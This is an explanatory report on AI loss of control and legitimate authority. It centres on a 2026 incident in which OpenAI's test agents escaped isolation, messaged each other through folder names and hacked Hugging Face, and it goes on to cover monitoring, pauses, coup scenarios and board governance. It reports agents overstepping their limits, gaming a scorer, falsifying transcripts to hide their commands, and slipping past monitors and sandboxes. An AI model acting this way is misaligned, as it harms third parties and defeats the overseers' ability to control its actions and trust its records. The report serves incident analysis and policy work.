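# When an AI developer or deployer loses legitimate control of its systems: removal, constraint and what follows

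## What does it mean to lose legitimate control of an AI system?

A company that trains an advanced AI system decides what the system learns, who may use it and what it may do. The company can lose this control in two ways. The system may act outside its instructions without anyone being able to stop it, or it may be following instructions from people who have no right to give them. Owners, courts, regulators and foreign states have different means of stepping in, and the appropriate one depends on what has gone wrong. The stakes are highest with strategic systems, meaning AI systems whose misuse or failure could do harm on a national scale or shift the balance of power.

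### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, broke into the servers of Hugging Face without being told to. Hugging Face hosts models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, issuing commands and reading the results. OpenAI published a technical report on the break-in on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, is based on the agents' messages and recorded reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research group.

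OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must use one particular flaw in a program to obtain a hidden string, the "flag". The company launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart from one another and off the internet. It switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure their full ability. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents later discussed among themselves came from those 198.

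On 8 July, agents stuck on such tasks got onto the public internet through Artifactory, an internal store of software packages that OpenAI had left within their reach. They also began leaving messages for each other in the names of its folders. Wijk and colleagues estimate that by 13 July roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents picked up login credentials exposed on the internet, uploaded a dataset built to make Hugging Face's servers return private files, and on 11 July ran their own commands on those servers. In under 13 hours they went from a single compromised process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

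The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents went online to look for solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents had figured out within hours how to compute any flag, but they expected the scorer to check their logs and fail them for taking a forbidden route. OpenAI used no such scorer, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the computed flag. Their recorded reasoning also shows that they recognised the attack as out of bounds and joined it anyway.

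OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face on 20 July, twelve days after they first got online and nine days after they first ran commands there. The attack had ended on 13 July, when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents. Many others had stopped at the same moment the day before, probably because some external process ended them. When Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI's staff found the link only after an alert on 19 July about agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

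OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, responders traced it to ExploitGym, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from OpenAI's report that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

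The evidence is stronger on what the agents did than on what OpenAI did. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises studying about 1,300 transcripts, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read them. OpenAI set the period under study and could redact non-public information, though the investigators say their text notes anything withheld that was important to their conclusions. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident, so the public has to rely mainly on the company's own account of who knew what in May and June.

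### Two questions

Neither report gives reason to doubt OpenAI's right to run its own models, but both describe a failure to control them. A thief who copies a model and runs it successfully has control without the right to it. Whether anyone controls an AI system is therefore a separate question from whether that person or organization has the right to. The controller is whoever actually decides what the system is trained, permitted and ordered to do, regardless of their title.

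| | With the right to control it | Without that right, or beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone controls the system | Ordinary operation: a company runs its model within the law and its own rules | Loss of authority: a thief runs stolen weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or a faction captures a company and gives its models orders |
| Nobody reliably controls it | Loss of control: OpenAI's agents in July 2026 | Both at once: a system escapes people who had seized it |

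The last cell could come about in a fairly simple way, although it sounds far-fetched. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, considers plotters who use an AI system whose hidden aims differ from theirs. The coup succeeds for a while, and then the system takes power from the plotters. Returning the system to its last controller would only put the plotters back in power, so whoever intervenes would have to find a different owner for the system while also trying to stop it.

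One copy of a model can be under legitimate control while another is not. Stealing weights means copying them, so the developer still has the original and may continue to run it legitimately while someone else uses the stolen copy.

### How much control has to go?

In the plain sense, loss of control means that systems act outside their controller's instructions and the controller cannot reliably stop them. Published definitions differ widely in how serious a case must be to count. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research by over 100 experts, reserve the term for cases in which one or more general-purpose systems have come to operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition instead spoke of "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues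 (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, pointed out that this left unclear whether cases with a possible but very costly recovery counted. The 2026 wording includes them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this narrow definition for emergency planning, arguing that catastrophes call for a different urgency from everything else.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses a much wider definition, covering any risk from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". By that standard, Stix and colleagues observe, loss of control already happened when a coding system wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. A bill by the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would count a system that merely operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended.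 In an interview for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect such events from public information, a policy practitioner called the term "poorly defined to date". Loss of control technically includes a chatbot slipping past one of its guardrails.

People can also lose control of AI systems gradually. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes active loss, where systems circumvent or oppose oversight, from passive loss, where people hand over important decisions because they trust the system or fear falling behind competitors. Passive loss can happen without any system disobeying anyone, and an outsider could not identify a single day when control ended.

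Some researchers use degrees of loss of control instead of a single threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has a warning scale that runs up to level 5, at which corrective measures no longer work. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees. "Deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss does great damage and is hard but possible to contain, and "strict" loss is permanent and total, as in human extinction. They place the border between the first two at about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure they adapt from an American government list of national-level threats. The scheme is useful but somewhat less precise than it looks, because they used the same estimate of economic cost for both of its axes, severity and persistence.

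Whether the July incident counts as a loss of control depends on which of these definitions is used. It counts under the European wording and the Senate bill, but not under the Safety Report's definition, because once OpenAI's staff understood what was going on, they stopped the evaluation, deleted 22 administrator accounts the agents had made for themselves and closed the routes out. It was probably a deviation on the scale of Stix and colleagues, unless the damage proves far greater than the known facts suggest.

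It is more useful to ask which part of control failed than whether the OpenAI case qualifies as a loss of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, which requires, among other things, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. OpenAI could intervene throughout, but its deciding failed on 27 June, when the run continued after an alarm, and its sensing failed for twelve days in July. If a regulator had asked OpenAI that month whether it could switch its agents off, it could truthfully have said yes. The paper adds that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. In this case, OpenAI's products kept working for its customers while its research agents were out of hand.

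### What there is to control

The weights of a model are files, and whoever copies them has the model. Compute, the chips and data centres on which models are trained and run, is bulky and hard to hide. The authorities can find a data centre and cut its power, but they may never know how many copies of a file exist. Even the rightful owner can miss a copy. OpenAI says that by 23 July it had shut down all work on the family of internal models behind the attack and locked down their weights, but that on 29 July it found another saved version and shut that down too.

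The model that drove the attack was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and gave to a small number of staff. Companies often use models internally before releasing them, or without releasing them at all. This is usually called internal deployment. Customers and outside researchers then have no chance to notice problems. The protections may also be weaker. In this case, OpenAI later found that a reviewing system it offers to customers would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions.

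A developer trains a model, and a deployer puts it to use. OpenAI was both in July, but a ministry that buys an AI system for its own offices is only a deployer. The developer can shut that system down if it runs on the developer's machines, but not if the ministry has a copy of the weights and runs it on its own compute. In that case, anyone who wants the system stopped has to deal with the ministry.

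### The right to be in charge

Legitimate authority over an AI system consists of legal title, proper procedure and a mandate. Title means that a person or body holds their position through law, ownership or appointment. Procedure means that they make decisions as the law and the organisation's own rules require, including any required votes, consultations or approvals. The mandate is the purpose and the limits that come with the position.

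A controller can fail on title, procedure or mandate while still satisfying the other two. If a board dismisses a chief executive who still holds the administrator passwords, she has lost title even if she keeps running the models for the same purposes and with the same sign-offs. A board with valid title fails on procedure if it votes to hand its most capable model to an outside partner without the safety review its charter demands. This is the mildest of the three failures, because the board can often hold the review and vote again. A minister who lawfully heads a government AI programme and follows every step on paper, but uses the system to track the opposition, has exceeded the mandate.

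The mandate causes the most trouble in practice because its limits are unclear. Officials may disagree in good faith about what a law permits, and in a constitutional crisis two authorities may each claim final authority. Staff loyalty and popularity do not settle such disputes, because they can keep someone in control for a long time without giving them any right to it.

A controller that loses control of a system does not, for that reason alone, lose the right to control it. But many mandates include a duty of care, and a developer that repeatedly lets its agents escape may eventually have broken the terms that gave it the right to control them.

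### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

Forethought worries about leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, most of whom start out with legitimate authority. It argues that AI systems could remove a check on their power by doing the work of soldiers, civil servants and workers. Every ruler so far has needed such people, and their refusal to cooperate has stopped many illegal orders.

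One way to lose legitimate control is to make AI systems openly loyal to institutional leaders, which can happen without a plot. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country under threat buys robot soldiers in a hurry. The head of state is commander-in-chief and presses for machines that obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. He can then use the robots to carry out an illegal order, acting well beyond his mandate while still holding office.

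Another is a secret loyalty, a disposition hidden in a model to serve a particular person or group. A chief executive whose AI workforce obeys only him could order it to build such a loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would pass it to their successors, and eventually the army would be using systems that have it. Forethought doubts that a buyer's tests would catch the loyalty if the developer's own AI were much more capable than the auditor's. A simple reading of the table fails in this case because the general who commands the system believes that he controls it and has every right to, while someone else actually controls it.

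The remaining route is exclusive access, in which a few people keep for themselves abilities in hacking, weapons design or political strategy. Forethought expects rising costs and government centralisation to reduce the number of leading developers, and expects security rules inside each one to shut out ordinary employees well before they shut out the chief executive. Exclusive access may break no law until somebody uses the advantage. It also makes the other routes easier, since a leader with the best AI can ask it how to get loyal systems adopted, or use it to plant a loyalty that others cannot find.

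The case for these routes rests on argument and invented scenarios. Forethought says the routes depend on AI far more capable than anything that existed in April 2025, and thought it would have been very difficult at that time to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model. Events since then support some routes more than others. OpenAI had a highly capable model that only a few of its staff used, which is exclusive access on a small scale. But neither investigation describes agents secretly serving someone. The agents ignored their instructions in order to pass a test, so a plotter could hardly have relied on them.

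### Constraint and removal

Anyone who steps in can either impose constraints or remove the controller. A constraint limits what the controller or the system may do but leaves the controller in place. OpenAI imposed several on itself in July, when it cut its agents' access to the network and stopped all training of the model that had led the attack. A removal takes the power to decide away from the controller, as when a board dismisses a chief executive or a court appoints someone to run a firm in place of its managers.

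How drastic a measure looks is not a reliable way to tell whether it is a removal or a constraint. An order to switch off every model a company owns is a constraint if the same people still decide what happens afterwards. Replacing the one official who approves training runs is a removal, even though it doesn't shut anything down.

A legitimate controller that has lost control of its systems and wants it back usually needs constraint and help. It knows the systems best, and replacing it during an emergency would lose that knowledge. The case for removal grows if it hides the problem or keeps failing. Constraining an illegitimate controller is at best a temporary measure, because that person still decides everything the constraint does not cover. But dismissing them does not change the model's weights, and they may still control the system if they kept a copy or if the model is secretly loyal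 to them.

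## Who can establish that control has been lost, and how sure must they be?

Before anyone constrains or removes a controller, somebody has to establish that it has lost control of its systems or the right to run them. The controller holds most of the evidence, since it owns the records of what its models did and employs the people who can read them. It also has reason to play an incident down, because it could lose customers, money and perhaps its independence after a bad finding. Sometimes the controller doesn't know about the incident itself. OpenAI didn't know for about a week that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

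Even when a company publishes an account, it decides what to include. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack left out the exact instructions it had given the agents. Without those instructions, readers cannot judge how far the company's wording contributed to the attack.

The records can also be wrong, because the system under suspicion helps to write them. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. About 7 per cent of the evaluated transcripts contained such falsifications. All were small and mostly meant to fool an automated scorer, but a system could use the same trick to hide its actions from its owner.

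Victims have their own records. Hugging Face published its account on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI did, with code and evidence from its own servers. When an incident stays within the developer's systems, only the developer has records, so everyone else depends on what it kept and chooses to share.

### The possible finders of fact

The company is usually the fastest and best-informed investigator, and it can hire help. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* names CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity firm, among the advisers OpenAI asked to validate its key findings. A company's findings are more credible when they go against its interests. OpenAI had little to gain from announcing that its agents had attacked another firm, so that admission is strong evidence, but someone else needs to check its assurances about how little damage the agents did.

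Employees may know about a problem long before any outsider does. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, imagine a developer where several employees fear a new system but don't know whom in government to call, or whether anyone would take them seriously. The paper recommends a hotline answered by people who can recognise an AI emergency, and regular government interviews with staff at the leading developers. The interviews have an advantage over the hotline because, when officials routinely talk to many employees, a manager cannot easily tell which of them raised the alarm.

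Employees who share information outside the company on their own risk their jobs. In early autumn 2026 OpenAI parted ways with three researchers who, it said, had mishandled sensitive information. The Wall Street Journal had reported that they allegedly shared it with an outside AI safety organisation, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. OpenAI did not specify what the information was, so the public cannot tell whether the three were warning about a danger, leaking trade secrets or both. Their former colleagues will probably be more careful about talking to outsiders after this.

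Outside evaluators can check a company's account, though so far they have done so on the company's terms. OpenAI first offered Wijk and colleagues two days on its premises, then invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps. The evaluators took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They stand by their conclusions, but disclosed that they had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

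On LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected that the investigators could not query the main model behind the attack, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. One asked for the access and editorial independence that America's National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates crashes. Another pointed to a footnote about the AI systems that had helped to read the transcripts. One system's account of an agent using stolen credentials to submit a disguised code change to Hugging Face did not make clear that this was malicious. A second system, used to check the first, flagged that account as possibly too harsh.

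METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data. It had already documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

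Evaluators without access can still judge from what companies publish, as the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) did with its five-level warning scale. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* puts the summer's incidents at level 2, which covers isolated incidents and converging research findings. Level 4 calls for widespread incidents, and its other signs include strategic concealment and measurable harm. The July attack involved concealment and harm but was not widespread, so one careful reader could rate it level 2 and another level 4.

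Regulators can demand information only where the law allows it. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes that two American agencies receive reports of AI incidents: the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, and CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI. Neither can currently require companies to report. The European Union requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but Mehta observes that tools built purely for internal use, as the model that led the July attack was, remain largely outside any formal regime.

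Mehta also argues that finding a danger is not the same as acting on it, and OpenAI's June alarm is an example. Mehta proposes sending reports through a government clearinghouse to expert groups that are independent of the reporting company and have agreed on their first steps in advance.

American state attorneys general have relied on their existing general powers. On 3 August, 15 states asked OpenAI's chief executive to preserve all records of the incident and to stop the company's internal cybersecurity evaluations, according to NTV's *OpenAI'a "kontrolden çıkan yapay zeka" soruşturması* (2026). Alabama's attorney general then demanded internal records and the identities of all employees who had worked on the tests. California opened an investigation in September and announced a subpoena about the security of OpenAI's models at the start of October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces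 California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The request to preserve records was the easiest of these steps and the most urgent, because a subpoena that arrives more than two months after an attack is useful only if the records still exist.

Courts can force disclosure too, and each side can challenge the other's evidence. This makes their findings hard to dismiss, but a full trial takes months or years, and until then the public has only each side's claims. Scott (2026), in *OpenAI (NASDAQ: OAI) Concealed Over 80 Autonomous Agent Control Failures*, relays an allegation from a California lawsuit that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing and privately told state investigators about it. Because the figure comes from one side of a dispute by way of a minor outlet, it deserves little weight until a court or the state confirms it.

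Intelligence services may be able to look for evidence without asking the controller first. The practitioners interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* had most confidence in monitoring network traffic to the few cloud companies that run advanced models, which resembles what signals intelligence agencies already do. The study found that public sources can reveal something odd but cannot confirm a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because many of the most telling traces are in private logs. Outsiders can see even less when a model runs entirely on its owner's machines. Intelligence services also have trouble convincing others, because they rarely show their sources. The American government's incorrect claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 relied partly on intelligence that other states could not check.

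### What RAND found

RAND, an American research organisation, studied detection and escalation a year before the July attack. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that detection relied on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little checking by independent evaluators. Models may also behave differently when tested. Often nobody monitors models that anyone can download and modify.

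They found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and developers' safety frameworks differed on how to escalate. They recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, that developers rehearse their escalation procedures, and that governments consider mandatory incident reports and whistleblower protection. Planning for the later stages has since advanced. Gruetzemacher (2026), for example, sets out how to contain and neutralise an escaped system, but such a plan is of limited use until someone establishes that a system has escaped.

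Starting in spring 2025, RAND also ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times, as described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). In each two-hour run, participants played senior members of the US National Security Council, with a facilitator as National Security Advisor, and had to recommend a course of action to the president.

In the first turn of the game, a cyberattack has hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people are dead in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in game time, the participants learn that the attackers are AI agents that no one controls. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun taking over factories.

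Fifty people took part in the four runs, counting each run separately. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Nine of the twelve people in the third group were junior analysts, while the fourth group was all officials.

In every run, participants argued first about who was behind the attack, because each possibility required a response incompatible with the others. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move forces to deter China around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI system had escaped, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks, which would be hard to request while mobilising against it. Participants also said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive measures. The government would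 depend on the companies that owned or ran the affected networks for information about what an AI system was doing.

They did find some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. These are fairly mild constraints.

The exercise is better evidence of what officials would want to know than of whether they could find it out, because RAND chose to emphasise loss of control and told participants the answer in the second turn. Real events have so far been slower and less dramatic. In July 2026, five days passed between Hugging Face's announcement of the break-in and OpenAI's public admission, and a government that blamed a foreign state during that time would have been wrong.

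### How sure is sure enough?

Investigators will rarely be certain in time, so they need a way to decide how much doubt is tolerable. A simple rule compares the cost of acting with the harm that acting is likely to prevent. Let p be the probability that control is lost, C the cost of acting, e the chance that acting works if control really is lost, and L the loss at stake. Acting costs C whether or not the suspicion is right, and on average it prevents a loss of p × e × L. It is worthwhile when

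p > C/(eL).

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the loss at stake is $100 billion and any measure has an even chance of working, so eL is $50 billion. A pause in operations that costs $2 billion is then justified once the probability that control has been lost exceeds 4 per cent. Removing the controller, which costs $20 billion, is justified only above 40 per cent.

Suppose a monitoring system catches 95 per cent of real losses of control and raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of other cases. Real losses occur in one case in 1,000. Among 100,000 cases, 100 are real losses, and the system catches 95 of them. It also raises 1,998 false alarms in the other 99,900 cases. Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms, or about 4.5 per cent, are real.

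| Evidence (invented figures) | Probability that control is lost | $2bn pause (above 4%) | $20bn removal (above 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm information | 0.1% | No | No |
| One alarm | About 4.5% | Yes, narrowly | No |
| Two independent alarms | About 69% | Yes | Yes |

A single alarm justifies the pause but falls far short of justifying removal. Catching every real case would raise the probability that control has been lost only to 4.8 per cent, whereas cutting false alarms from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent would raise it to 32 per cent. A second alarm of the same quality would raise it even more, but only if it is independent of the first. Two monitors that read the same falsified log will produce the same error. Evidence from victims, cloud companies and employees is therefore valuable, even when less detailed than the developer's own.

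The rule compares acting with doing nothing, but a real decision-maker usually has several options. If a pause and a removal are equally likely to work, nobody should pay ten times as much for the removal. Suppose instead that the removal works 80 per cent of the time and the pause 50 per cent. The removal is then better than doing nothing if the decision-maker is more than 25 per cent sure that control has been lost. It is better than the pause only if they are more than 60 per cent sure, because the extra 30 percentage points of effectiveness must justify spending an extra $18 billion.

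The formula also leaves out whether a decision can be undone. A company can end an unnecessary pause within a week, but if its managers and engineers leave, it may never get them back. Some losses are also permanent, and human extinction has no sensible dollar value. If L is large enough, the rule justifies almost any intervention on almost any suspicion, so anyone who wants to seize a company has an incentive to exaggerate the danger.

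A pause gives investigators time to gather better evidence, a benefit the formula leaves out. But waiting to impose one can let the system spread. If the chance that a pause works falls from 50 to 10 per cent in the meantime, the threshold for the same pause rises from 4 to 20 per cent. An authority that insists on proof may therefore get it only after the pause has stopped being worthwhile.

It helps to choose the thresholds before an emergency. Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments set "red lines" that would activate an emergency plan, and the AI Kill Switch Act and California's proposal both contain legal triggers. A threshold written in advance is harder to adjust to suit whoever wants to act, but it may not fit the emergency that occurs.

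### When outsiders decide who has authority

Probabilities are less helpful when the dispute is about authority. Investigators may know exactly who is giving orders to an AI system and still disagree about whether that person has the right to. Normally a court decides, but sometimes one party influences the court or the court cannot sit, and outsiders have to judge for themselves. West Africa has had two such cases in recent decades, both about elections.

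In 2005, the government of Côte d'Ivoire and its opponents signed a peace agreement that invited the United Nations to take part in the work of the bodies running the next election. The UN Security Council later gave the head of the UN mission there the task of certifying every stage of the election. After the run-off on 28 November 2010, the electoral commission announced that the challenger, Alassane Ouattara, had won with 54 per cent. The Constitutional Council, led by an ally of President Laurent Gbagbo, cancelled votes in parts of the north and declared Gbagbo the winner on 3 December.

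The head of the UN mission, Choi Young-jin, certified Ouattara's victory the same day. His staff had their own copies of the polling stations' tally sheets. Choi said Ouattara would have won even if the UN had accepted all of Gbagbo's complaints. The regional bloc ECOWAS and the African Union sided with Ouattara within days. Gbagbo nevertheless stayed until his arrest in April 2011, after fighting that killed about 3,000 people.

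The Gambia's election of December 2016 had no agreed outside certifier. Yahya Jammeh, who had ruled since a coup in 1994, lost to Adama Barrow and conceded on television, but rejected the result a week later. The Supreme Court could not hear his challenge because it did not have enough judges. ECOWAS treated the result declared by the electoral commission as final and said it would enforce that result. Barrow took the oath at the Gambian embassy in Senegal on 19 January 2017, as Jammeh's term ended. Jammeh left the country two days later, after ECOWAS troops had crossed the border.

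ECOWAS managed without a certifier because the facts were unusually clear. The commission had declared a winner, the loser had admitted defeat, and everyone knew when his term ended. In Côte d'Ivoire, two national institutions had named different winners. The UN's agreed role mattered more there because both sides had accepted it before they knew who would lose, and because it gave Choi evidence that did not pass through either side.

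An AI developer could agree to something similar in its licence or its contracts with major customers. It would name a certifier and the facts to be certified, and send the certifier a continuous copy of its logs. The certifier needs that copy as much as it needs the formal role. Without it, the certifier would have to request records after an incident from the people it is investigating.

The comparison is limited because Choi checked a count on a known date, while the date of a loss of control can't be known in advance. Judging whether a company can still reliably stop its systems is also harder than counting votes. A certifier is probably best suited to narrower questions, such as whether an ordered shutdown took place or whether the board followed its own rules when it dismissed the chief executive.

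Agreement in advance also failed to prevent the worst outcome in Côte d'Ivoire. The constitution gave the Constitutional Council the last word on results, the UN's mandate provided for a separate certification, and the two sides had no agreed rule for which would prevail if they conflicted. Gbagbo's supporters could therefore call Choi's decision foreign interference. A certifier of AI systems would face the same problem if the company's board or a national court contradicted it, unless the agreement said who prevails. Choi also could not make Gbagbo leave, and a certifier could not switch off an AI system either.

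A certifier can also fail by withholding a finding. If it relies on a developer for access or future work, it has reason to delay an unwelcome finding, much as Wijk and colleagues worried about scaring companies away. An agreement can reduce this temptation by having the certifier paid from a source the developer doesn't control and by requiring it to publish a finding by a fixed deadline, even if the finding is that it cannot tell whether control has been lost.

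## Can the company stop its systems or remove its own leaders?

Once a loss of control is discovered, the company is usually the first able to act. It can stop its own computers without court approval, and its board can dismiss a chief executive within hours. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, each stopped part of its work in 2026. The best-known attempt to remove an AI company's leader, at OpenAI in November 2023, failed within five days.

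### What the companies paused in 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed the affected work piece by piece to decide what could safely resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on 18 August, describes a further two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results, on the latest models meant for deployment. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

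The July attack was one trigger, and another was early evidence that Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities. From 7 August OpenAI treated Astra as possibly critical. Much of the work on the model then had to wait until OpenAI had moved it to more secure environments.

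In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their own test environments. In some cases the agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI published its own account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October. As far as its public statements show, no general training pause has been in force since. OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within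 its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Anthropic's pauses were narrower. After OpenAI's disclosure, it searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

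*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for companies that claim they can stop their systems. Such a company should name a person, give a date and a number that others can measure, and point to a stop that someone has used or has tested under independent observation. OpenAI had used its stop, and its August post gave dates and numbers but named nobody. Outsiders therefore can't tell who ordered the pause, whether a colleague responsible for revenue could have overruled that person, or who would answer for ending the pause too early.

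### OpenAI's emergency response

OpenAI's revised response starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, a small unit of text. The detectors pass anything suspicious to more capable automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a detection. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The company expects them to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

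The 30-minute rule shifts the burden of proof, so the staff who let the run continue after the 27 June alarm would have had to show that nothing was wrong. Pausing within an hour of detection would probably also have been fast enough against the July attack, which took many hours.

OpenAI says its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. But OpenAI built the monitoring after studying that attack in detail, so it should be expected to catch it, and the next attack may look different. The monitoring also uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it watches, so a company short of chips will be tempted to monitor less.

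Tests give some reason to doubt that the monitors are reliable. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic tested its own monitors on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. Axios reports that the monitors missed half of the attacks all ten times and caught only eight all ten times.

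OpenAI eventually wants shutdowns for severe problems to happen without any human decision. This would avoid the delay of waiting for a person to act and prevent a manager from deciding that a run is too important to stop. The company would also depend more on its detectors, because a false alarm could halt weeks of work and nobody would be on call to catch a problem the detectors missed.

### Five days in November 2023

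In 2023 a non-profit with a six-member board controlled OpenAI's business. Three of the directors worked for the company: chief executive Sam Altman, president and board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. Investors and other staff had no vote. A majority of the board, or four directors, could dismiss the chief executive.

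On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman on a video call. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman as chair and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, learned of the decision minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned that evening, and several senior researchers followed.

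By Saturday investors were pressing for Altman's return. A senior manager told staff that the dismissal was not over malfeasance or the company's safety practices, and the board offered no fuller explanation. Altman came to the office on Sunday to discuss coming back, but the talks failed. The directors replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Late that night, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

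On Monday OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to join them unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. The letter said Microsoft had assured OpenAI's employees that it had jobs for all of them. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced a deal to bring Altman back as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him.

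The board always had the legal authority to dismiss Altman. A review by the law firm WilmerHale found in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, although Altman's conduct had not required his removal. But the directors lacked the power to make the dismissal last. They had no successor whom the staff would follow, no public reason that the staff accepted, and no support from the company that supplied their computing power.

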